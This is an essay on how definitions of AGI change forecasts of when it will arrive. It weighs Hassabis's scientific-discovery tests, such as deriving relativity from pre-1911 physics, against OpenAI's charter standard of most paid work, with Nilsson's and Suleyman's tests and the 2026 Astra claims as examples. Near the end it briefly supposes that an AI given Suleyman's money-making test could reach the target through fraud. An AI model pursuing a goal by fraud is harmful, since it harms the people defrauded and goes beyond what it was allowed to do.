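# What Counts as AGI: Scientific Discovery or Paid Work, and How the Choice Changes the Forecast

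## What AI leaders say about how close AGI is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Several AI companies say they aim to build it, and their leaders disagree about how close it is. Some think it already exists, while others think it is a few years away. They disagree partly about what today's systems can do and partly about what "human-level" and "wide" mean, since the field has never agreed on a definition of either.

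### The Astra announcements of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

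Brockman had explained some of that caution in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. OpenAI's founders had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI. Brockman said that moment never came because people have their own definitions and the idea has turned out "blurry". He estimated that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That estimate depends on other people's definitions as much as on the model, and it would be hard to prove wrong.

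Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," crediting Astra. (Huang had resigned by mid-November, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026).) Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for Astra's training run and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry's claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say AGI had arrived. He clearly did, which is a reason to examine the claim closely but doesn't show that it is false.

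The larger problem is that neither Brockman's claim nor Huang's can be checked. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. When Huang made an earlier declaration of AGI on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, he defined it as an AI that could create a $1 billion company, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). His September post did not mention that definition. On an earnings call between the two declarations, he called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026).

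OpenAI's official launch posts listed test scores and did not use the term AGI. One of the most discussed scores came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so it has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. Brockman declared the test "saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that presents the test to the model and carries its moves back) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning state from one request to the next. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation called this meaningful progress and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

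Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but matching a child at every trivial task is a strict requirement, because a system could outdo most adults at most things and still fail it.

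Investors did not react as though something momentous had happened. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, although CoreWeave, a cloud company that depends heavily on OpenAI's business, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor gauge because they reflect too many other things. He prefers real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so investors who expected AI to bring growth of 5% or 10% a year would have pushed rates far above where they are. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's release barely moved them. Real rates are decent evidence of what investors expect for growth but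 weaker evidence about AGI, since a system could match human abilities for some time before the effects appeared in the economy.

### The latest statements side by side

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less attached to the term AGI than the company's president. Shortly before the Astra launch, he called it a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported, and in the same conversation said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". Altman had also said in 2026 that OpenAI might have an AGI-level system internally by the end of the year, according to ZN.ua's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. If the term has no fixed meaning, a person can sincerely say that AGI is nearly here, that many people would say it is here now, and that the question doesn't matter. By December Altman was using a different term, saying on a podcast released on the 6th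 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, and it has no agreed threshold either.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave the clearest contrary answer when he told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off. Kanchwala takes this to mean roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He thinks today's models fall short of AGI in consistent reasoning and original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

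His fellow co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. He has long estimated about a 50% chance of reaching it by 2028. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. That forecast is now nearly two years old and implies a date between January 2027 and January 2028.

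| Who | Date | What they said about timing | Definition given with the statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | "I think we're there" | None given; left to the reader | The Next Web |
| Jensen Huang, then Nvidia | 6 September 2026 | "AGI has arrived" | None given | The Next Web |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Two to three years | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Kanchwala |
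| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Long-standing estimate | About 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks a typical person can do | Legg's own interviews |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 6 December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity"; no date for AGI | None given | Sanders |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | Two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Kanchwala |

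The three people who defined AGI when giving their forecasts all placed it in the future, while the two who said it had arrived did not define it. With so few people, this could easily be chance, and Huang broke the pattern in March by giving a definition and saying it had been met. The pattern is still a reason to compare the dates carefully. Hassabis and Amodei both said "two to three years", but 21 months apart and about different things.

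### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud appears to have been the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on future weapons called *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He used it for AI that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The phrase caught on only after Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it around 2002 to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was looking for a title for a book of essays on machines that could think in a broad sense.

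The word "general" was a criticism of the rest of the field. Most AI researchers at the time built systems for one job, such as playing chess, and aiming for more was bad for a career. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that anyone who spoke of "building real thinking machines" then looked like "a nutcase". His circle fully expected machines to surpass people eventually, but called that stage artificial superintelligence. Goertzel regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the way there.

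Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, while others use it to mean something else, such as consciousness. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were general but not very good. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay, arguing that the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

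Other veterans of the early movement disagree. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than a person reads, whereas current models take in much of the internet. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark. The original meaning of the term therefore doesn't settle the present argument, because people who were there at the start, or who appeal to that meaning, still disagree.

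The shift in emphasis from breadth to superhuman skill matters for forecasts. Looking at the same systems, someone who keeps the older emphasis can say that AGI has already arrived, while someone who uses the newer one can say that it is years away.

### The four parts of a forecast

A predicted date for AGI depends on a standard, a way to measure it, a threshold and a set of beliefs about progress. The standard is the kind of achievement the forecaster would count as AGI. Most published forecasts give the date but omit at least one of these four parts.

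Operationalisation means turning a standard in words into something people can measure and judge. One widely cited definition, that AGI matches or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", can't be tested as it stands. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks that Roytburg presents as a way to make the idea tangible, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Much of a definition's meaning can be lost in this step. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the point to Information Age about another of OpenAI's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". She said "smarter" sounds intuitive "until you try to turn it into something scientifically measurable", and asked which humans, at what,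 and with what tools.

A benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and is the most common form of measurement in AI. The threshold is the score or level of performance at which someone will say the standard has been met. Marcus and Brundage set theirs at eight tasks out of ten, which they would treat as strong evidence of generality. A stricter judge could agree with them on all the facts but require all ten tasks, and so forecast a later date.

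A benchmark is saturated when systems score so high on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a better model could gain at most 2.4 points. Saturating a benchmark falls far short of reaching AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation gives the same warning about its own test.

The remaining part, beliefs about progress, covers how fast a person expects scores to rise and what obstacles they foresee. A forecast is a belief about the earliest date *t* at which *M*(*t*) ≥ *T*, where *M* is performance on the chosen measure and *T* is the threshold. The standard affects the forecast through the choice of *M*.

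Two people can differ on any one of the four and agree on the rest. Suppose both accept ARC-AGI-3 as the measure and 90% as the threshold. If one goes by the foundation's standard harness and the other by the adapter, the first will say Astra failed and the second will say it passed. Beliefs about progress can also change on their own. Hassabis, for example, shortened his forecast during 2026 from 3–5 years to 2–3 years, while his reported definition stayed broadly the same. Someone with a demanding standard who expects fast progress may also name the same year as someone with a modest standard who expects slow progress, so a listener can learn very little from their agreement on the year.

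AI leaders disagree most openly about the standard for AGI, and much of the argument is between two standards. Under the work standard, a system is AGI if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. Its supporters look for evidence in offices and freelance markets, and in whether a business could hand a job over to the system. The discovery standard requires a system to produce original scientific ideas of the kind that great scientists have produced. Hassabis has proposed testing this by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

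## AGI as the ability to make scientific discoveries

Hassabis has made the fullest case for the discovery standard, which he derives from a much broader definition of AGI. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quotes him at Davos in January describing AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". That includes the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Some people have produced new theories of physics, so an AI that couldn't produce one would not meet this definition, however well it did everything else.

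### The brain as the only example

Hassabis sets the bar there because he sees the human brain as the "only existence proof" that general intelligence is possible, meaning the only known example of it. He explains this in Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. People whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented the scientific method, telescopes and computers, and Hassabis takes this ability to learn almost anything as the mark of generality. He compares the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. A real brain has limited time and memory, so each person has to specialise.

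Hassabis concludes that nobody will know for sure that they have built a fully general system until it matches everything the brain can do. This is sensible as a rule of caution, because the brain is the only confirmed example of general intelligence and people can't tell which of its abilities are essential. Matching all of them is the safest way to avoid missing one. But some may not be essential, and a system could be general without them, just as an aeroplane can fly without being able to land on a twig. If the argument is only about certainty, AGI could arrive some time before anyone could justifiably announce it. At Davos, Hassabis went further and made the full range of human abilities part of the definition of AGI.

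Hassabis's interest in range goes back to his student days, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov. In a conversation at Stanford, he said Kasparov impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could compete with it at chess and also speak five languages and drive a car (McDowell, 2026).

### The Einstein test and the invention of Go

The Einstein test checks for the part of the human range that Hassabis thinks AI most clearly lacks. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he described a version with a 1911 cutoff at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The target in that version is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Kanchwala still attributed that version to him in October. The cutoff is 1910 in the conversation with Manyika. Another version, quoted in *Demis Hassabis* (2026), has a 1901 cutoff, and its target is what Einstein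 did in 1905, including special relativity, his theory of space and time for observers in steady motion.

Examiners can mark an attempt at an old discovery because they already know the answer. Ending the training data before the discovery also rules out recall. Today's models were trained on many explanations of relativity, so they could repeat one without discovering anything.

The choice of year changes what the test measures. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. General relativity grew out of both, so a system with the 1911 cutoff could build on work Einstein had already done. A system with the 1901 cutoff would have to discover special relativity without such help, but the mathematics is much simpler than that of general relativity. It isn't obvious which version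 is harder.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a reason for choosing relativity. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) argues that neither deduction, which applies a known rule to a case, nor induction, which infers a rule from many cases, explains how Einstein found general relativity. Einstein had too little data to infer the theory from a pattern, and he couldn't deduce its axioms because deduction starts from axioms. He described the missing step as a "jump" from experience to axioms. Philosophers call this step abduction, which means inventing an explanation that would account for the observations.

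Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them, but is structurally incapable of making the jump to those assumptions itself. His historical case shows fairly well that this jump is a separate step from working out the consequences. It is much weaker support for the claim that language models can never make the jump. Experiments are a better way to settle that claim. Researchers have begun training models on historical texts to test it, but none has come close to passing so far.

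Hassabis also asks whether an AI could invent a game as elegant as Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol using strategies that human players had never found. Hassabis considers those strategies novel ideas but thinks there are higher levels of creativity. AlphaGo started with a board, rules and a definition of winning, while someone inventing a game has to decide what would make it worth playing.

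The physicist David Deutsch had drawn a similar contrast using chess. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argued that an AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also refuse to play, give up a winning line for a more interesting one, or invent a new game. But programmers improved chess engines by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards checkmate.

The Go question is much harder to grade than the relativity question, because elegance has no correct answer to check against and Go earned its reputation over many centuries of play. Nobody knows who invented Go, and if it developed over generations, it is an odd thing to demand of a single mind.

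### Solving a problem, posing one and creating a theory

Hassabis ranks scientific achievements by how much of the thinking someone else has already done. He ranks solving a problem someone else posed lowest, and he puts AlphaFold in that category, even though it won him a share of a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. An average protein could fold in about 10^300 ways, far too many to check, so the system learned from roughly 150,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment.

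Hassabis and Manyika say a problem suits this approach when it has a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding had all of these, and biologists had wanted a solution for fifty years. People had chosen the question and decided what would count as an answer before AlphaFold found the answers.

He applies the same reasoning to the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which AI systems have now solved. In January he told Kantrowitz that solving any number of them was still far from true invention. Four months later an AI disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called the result a genuine conceptual advance. The AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it was still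 combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. So solving a problem can involve some invention, and the lowest rank covers a wide range of work.

Hassabis ranks posing a meaningful new conjecture above solving an existing problem. One of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of it in November 2026. By Hassabis's ranking, that proof falls short of the achievement he is waiting for, which is to pose a conjecture as Riemann did.

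Hassabis's reason is that "asking the right question is the hardest part of science". That is doubtful for the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann stated it almost in passing and set the proof aside after a few brief attempts, and mathematicians have failed to find one in the more than a century and a half since. A better reason to rank posing above solving is that they are different abilities. A system could be excellent at proving what people ask it to prove but unable to identify questions worth asking. Conjectures are also easy to produce, since a computer can print thousands of unproved statements in a second. Hassabis would count only those that mathematicians agree are very meaningful, which makes expert opinion part of the test.

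A new theory ranks highest because it can replace the concepts people used to state the problem. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without an ether. An AI that proposed Lorentz's answer would have solved the problem as physicists then understood it, but still failed the Einstein test.

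The ranks overlap in other cases, such as general relativity, which was both a new theory and the answer to a question others were already asking. By 1912 several physicists were trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory before Einstein finished his own.

### Altman's question to Deutsch

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman suggested his own discovery test in a public conversation with Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation. The test involved quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to fit gravity into quantum theory, which already covers the other three fundamental forces. Altman asked whether a future model, GPT-8, would be AGI if it solved the problem and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen to work on it. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI...* quotes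 the question, including Altman's proviso that the result might still look like ordinary language-model output. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

Deutsch cares more about the request for an explanation than about the physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and only secondarily about acting on them. In his view, science starts when someone notices a problem, and then proceeds by guessing at explanations and criticising them. A program that turned a prompt into a theory of quantum gravity would have skipped the first step. He thinks general intelligence consists of picking a problem for reasons of one's own.

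This seems to conflict with his 2019 essay, where he writes that an AGI has "no fixed, testable criterion" for a successful output. The two positions are compatible if the test serves only as evidence after the fact. In the essay, he objects mainly to setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it, and he accepts Alan Turing's supposition that people will know an AGI when they see one. A laboratory would therefore spoil the test if it trained a model specifically to solve quantum gravity and tell a good story about it.

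The story is the test's weak point because language models have been trained on many scientists' memoirs and can write a convincing account of why someone chose a problem, whether or not it is true. Judges would need records of how the system came to work on quantum gravity as well as its own explanation. Altman stipulated that the theory was right, but judges would have to confirm it, which could take decades of experiments. The Einstein test avoids that wait because physicists have been checking relativity for more than a century.

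Recent work shows why it is worth asking who chose the problem. AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantum gravity in November 2026, but VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Even if the framework is correct, it wouldn't meet Altman's description.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted an example to convince a sceptical physicist, he chose a scientific discovery. He was asking a question and didn't adopt a new definition, but the exchange suggests that people who use the work standard may also regard a great discovery as stronger proof of AGI.

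### Would ordinary people pass?

Almost nobody would pass the Einstein test. About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1915, and one of them completed general relativity. Most of the others had no training in physics, but almost none of the trained physicists found it either. We usually consider these people generally intelligent, so a test they would fail may measure genius rather than general intelligence.

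Kantrowitz raised a version of this objection at Davos, suggesting that a system able to do everything on Hassabis's list would be superintelligent. "Of course not," Hassabis answered, because Einstein and Richard Feynman came up with new theories using human brains. Such achievements are rare but within reach of the brain's architecture. He would reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that can do things no human can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

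That answers the point about superintelligence, since anything a person has done is within the human range. But it changes the comparison from one person to human minds as a class. Hassabis wants one system that could potentially do what Einstein did and what Mozart did, and no person has done both. He also wants it to have the physical intelligence of elite athletes, which goes well beyond the cognitive abilities in his definition.

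Comparing an AI with the whole class makes some sense, because developers train a single system on the writings of millions of people and then run huge numbers of copies for every kind of job. The system is therefore more like a workforce than a single employee. A person who can't do physics can ask a physicist, but an AI can't get that help from its copies if they all lack the same ability.

If the AI is compared with the class, though, it should get more than one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 1.8 billion, the crude human rate, a million attempts would give only about a 0.06% chance of success. The rate among trained physicists was far higher, so this exaggerates the difficulty. Still, a system could match humanity's talent for discovery and fail a single run. Hassabis doesn't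 specify how many runs to allow in any of his versions.

The reply also assumes that Einstein and everyone else have essentially the same mental equipment. Deutsch defended a strong form of this assumption on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when the interviewer asked whether people who struggle with simple everyday tasks could ever explain quantum computing. He accepted that brain damage can set limits, but said that a difficulty affecting 24% of the population must lie in people's software (roughly, what they have learned) rather than their hardware. He argues that any universal computer can emulate any other, which leaves only differences of speed and memory. Those differences could be decisive in practice, because a person who needed a thousand years to find general relativity would not live long enough to do it. Hassabis needs only the weaker claim that Einstein's brain was a human one.

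Deutsch's account of prehistory is a problem for anyone who treats discovery as a requirement for general intelligence. He argues that early humans were already creative thinkers, because even learning a language involves guessing what other people mean. Yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, which he attributes to cultures that suppressed new ideas. If he is right, a mind can be generally intelligent and still fail the Einstein test, as early humans would have.

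### What a pass would show

Hassabis has given different accounts of what passing would prove. The table sets them beside Deutsch's answer to Altman.

| Who and when | The achievement | What it would show | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch, September 2025 | Solving quantum gravity and explaining the choice of problem | Convincing evidence of general intelligence | The Decoder |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | A new theory of physics, alongside new kinds of art and physical skill | AGI requires all of these | Kantrowitz |
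| Hassabis, in the 2026 conversation with Manyika | General relativity from a 1910 cutoff; several inventions on the level of Go | AGI requires such leaps, but several inventions would only make a system a candidate | Hassabis and Manyika |
| Hassabis, February 2026 | General relativity from a 1911 cutoff | "That would be AGI" | Asia Business Daily |
| Hassabis, April 2026 | Einstein's 1905 work from a 1901 cutoff | AI would be on the verge of being able to invent | *Demis Hassabis* |

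The February remark makes passing sufficient for AGI, but it comes from a Korean newspaper's translated report, so the exact wording is weak evidence. The conversation with Manyika is more detailed and more demanding, because Hassabis wants several clear examples of invention first, followed by exhaustive testing for flaws. He complains that models able to solve Olympiad problems can still make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone rephrases the question. A system could derive general relativity and still have this fault.

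Windows Central makes a related objection to Altman's test, that solving quantum gravity wouldn't show mastery of a wide range of subjects. How much this matters depends on what generality means. Deutsch believes that all thinking creates explanations in fundamentally the same way, so a system that had truly created one in physics could create them in other fields. Hassabis treats generality as covering the range of human abilities, which one success can't establish.

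Hassabis treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and it is necessary only because he defines AGI by everything human minds can do. Someone who takes "human-level" to mean the level of a typical person has no reason to require a pass. They could still accept one as strong evidence of AGI, because it is hard to see how a system could reach general relativity from the physics of 1911 without a great deal of understanding. A fail would be much weaker evidence against AGI, since nearly every person would fail too.

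## AGI as the ability to do most paid work

An AI meets the work standard if it can do what ordinary people do for a living, even if it can't match a genius. The best-known wording is in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The looser definition in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, systems "generally smarter than humans", doesn't mention work.

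The charter's definition had a practical purpose. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that rule, someone would have to decide what it means for AI to outperform people at most work, and then forecast when that would happen.

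### The case for judging AI by work

Paid work requires a very wide range of abilities, such as repairing engines, checking accounts, calming frightened patients and arguing in court, and nobody chose these tasks with AI in mind. A benchmark contains far fewer tasks, and developers can train a system to do well on them without much improving its other abilities. Training narrowly for thousands of occupations at once is much harder. A single system that could do most of them would have many of the abilities people mean by general intelligence.

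Paid work is also checked by the people who buy it. Someone who pays for a website loses money if it's broken, so they have a reason to notice, regardless of how the builder scored on a test. This check is imperfect, since clients often can't spot bad legal or medical advice, and firms may keep human staff because of regulation, liability or habit. The charter defines AGI by ability, so if the market is slow to adopt it, AGI could exist before there is market evidence of it.

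The other half of the case for this definition is that AI changes society through its effect on work. Most adults depend on wages, and governments depend on taxing them. OpenAI's charter commits the company to spreading the benefits of AGI and preventing undue concentrations of power, and both become urgent when machines can do most jobs. An AI that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would astonish physicists but might not change most people's working lives for years.

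AI that could do most paid work would transform society, which is a very good reason for governments and employers to watch the work standard. But steam engines transformed society too, so this is a weaker reason to treat meeting the standard as a sign of intelligence. The claim that such AI would be *generally intelligent* has to rest on the wide range of tasks that paid work involves.

### Nilsson's employment test

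The idea is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs they could do acceptably.

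The Foresight Institute quotes Nilsson's proposal at length. His sample of jobs included computer programmers, paralegals and financial examiners, as well as dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

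Humans collectively do all of these jobs, but no one person does. Nilsson's reply compares one machine with the whole species, as Hassabis does when he cites Einstein. Nilsson had a better answer, though. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him as calling for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people can do. Most people could learn many jobs, even though they hold only a few in a lifetime. If the test is whether a system can learn a new job when taught, an ordinary person would do fairly well.

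Adams and eleven colleagues, including Goertzel and Bach, adopted Nilsson's goal for pragmatic reasons. They thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in fine detail, and a high-level goal was the best they could agree on.

Nilsson claimed that if AI reached human level, machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. OpenAI turned that consequence into the definition of AGI, but machines could do most paid work without human-level AI. Thousands of special-purpose machines might together do most paid tasks even if none could learn anything outside its own job. Nilsson explicitly rejected that approach, while OpenAI's charter arguably allows it by using the plural "systems". OpenAI also raised the standard for each job from doing it acceptably to doing it better than people.

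### What the charter's words leave open

The charter sets no numerical threshold for *highly autonomous*. If a person spends six minutes checking each hour of an AI's work, one reviewer could oversee ten systems, and the work would need a tenth as much human time as before. An employer would probably call that automation, but a strict reader of the charter could point out that a person still approves everything.

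Testing whether an AI can *outperform* people requires a measure of performance and a person to compare it with. An AI translator that is slightly less accurate than a professional but costs a hundredth as much is better value but lower quality. Most customers might prefer it, though a company translating the instructions for a medicine probably shouldn't. The person could be a typical worker in the occupation or the best one, and could work with or without AI tools. If the person can use the same AI, the AI alone has to beat the two together, which it may never do while the person adds anything. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as doing tasks "as well or better than a human", which lowers the requirement from beating people to matching them.

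*Economically valuable* work usually means work that someone will pay for, so the same childcare counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. This is a strange way to define intelligence, but it has the advantage that statisticians already collect data on wages and hours.

The trouble with *most* is easiest to see with numbers. Here is an invented economy with three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages |
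|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 40% | 55% |
| Physical work | 45% | 30% |
| In-person care | 15% | 15% |

An AI in this economy outperforms people at all desk work and at nothing else. Desk work accounts for 55% of wages but only 40% of hours, so the AI counts as AGI if "most paid work" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

The AI also passes only narrowly by wages. It needs more than half of all wages, and desk work supplies only 55%, so it has to beat people at about 91% of desk work as measured by pay. An AI that was better at nine tenths of it would fail by either count. If the last tenth is the hardest to automate, closing that small gap could take several years. Counting occupations doesn't help much, because the answer depends on how finely somebody divides them. Splitting "programmer" into ten job titles would bring the same AI closer to passing.

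### Whether physical work counts

The charter's definition covers "work" without qualification, so on a plain reading it includes laying bricks and washing dishes. Nilsson clearly meant to include such jobs. Fortune's paraphrase limits the definition to "cognitive tasks", and many people who discuss AGI make the same restriction without saying so.

In the invented economy, whether to count physical work matters more than whether to measure work by wages or hours. Without physical work, desk work makes up 73% of the remaining hours and 79% of the remaining wages, so the same AI passes comfortably by either measure.

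A good argument for leaving out physical work is that a person who can't move their limbs is no less intelligent for it. Including it makes the arrival of AGI depend on motors, batteries and how quickly factories can build robots. But a definition that leaves it out is a weaker guide to social change, since 45% of working hours in the example could carry on much as before. Either choice is reasonable, but a date based on the work standard means very little until the forecaster has made one.

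### When machines change what counts as work

A harder problem is that AI can change the economy used to judge it. Suppose competition from the AI halves the pay for desk work in the invented economy, while hours and all other pay stay the same. Desk work's share of wages falls from 55% to 38%, so the AI no longer passes when measured by wages, although it is as capable as before. A fall in desk pay of just over 18% would be enough to make it fail.

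People also move into new kinds of work. In 1850 more than half of American workers worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. If the test used a list of jobs from 1850 and ignored the need for autonomy, farm machinery alone would come close to doing "most" work, even though it isn't close to being AGI. People tend to be paid for work that machines can't yet do as well or as cheaply, so a test based on current jobs gets harder as machines improve.

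One solution is to fix the list of tasks, and the weight of each, at a stated date, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. The definition then stays the same as AI takes over tasks, and people can check a forecast years later against the list its author used. But the list becomes outdated. An AI that could do all the work of 2018 might be unable to do most of the work of 2035, and someone worried about jobs would care more about 2035.

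Employment figures are a poor substitute for a test of ability, even with a fixed list. The Foresight Institute explains this using the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can usually gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or inspect ten houses in a day, while a person can write one report or inspect one house. For each house inspected, the AI writes ten fewer reports, while the person writes only one fewer. Both can gain if the person inspects houses and the AI writes reports.

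People could therefore still have jobs after AI had overtaken them at every task, so full employment wouldn't prove that AGI hadn't arrived. The argument depends on the AI's time being scarce. If another copy costs almost nothing to run, there is little reason to save its time for reports. The law also doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. The Foresight Institute quotes the economist Robin Hanson on a scenario that many technologists find plausible, in which machines do almost all jobs for less than it costs a person to survive.

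### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test that doesn't rely on a list of jobs. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he suggested giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing. People could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents.

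By January 2026, Suleyman had become Microsoft's AI chief and had added that the AI must make the money legally, as Agarwal (2026) reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. This was a sensible addition, because an AI could otherwise reach the target through fraud.

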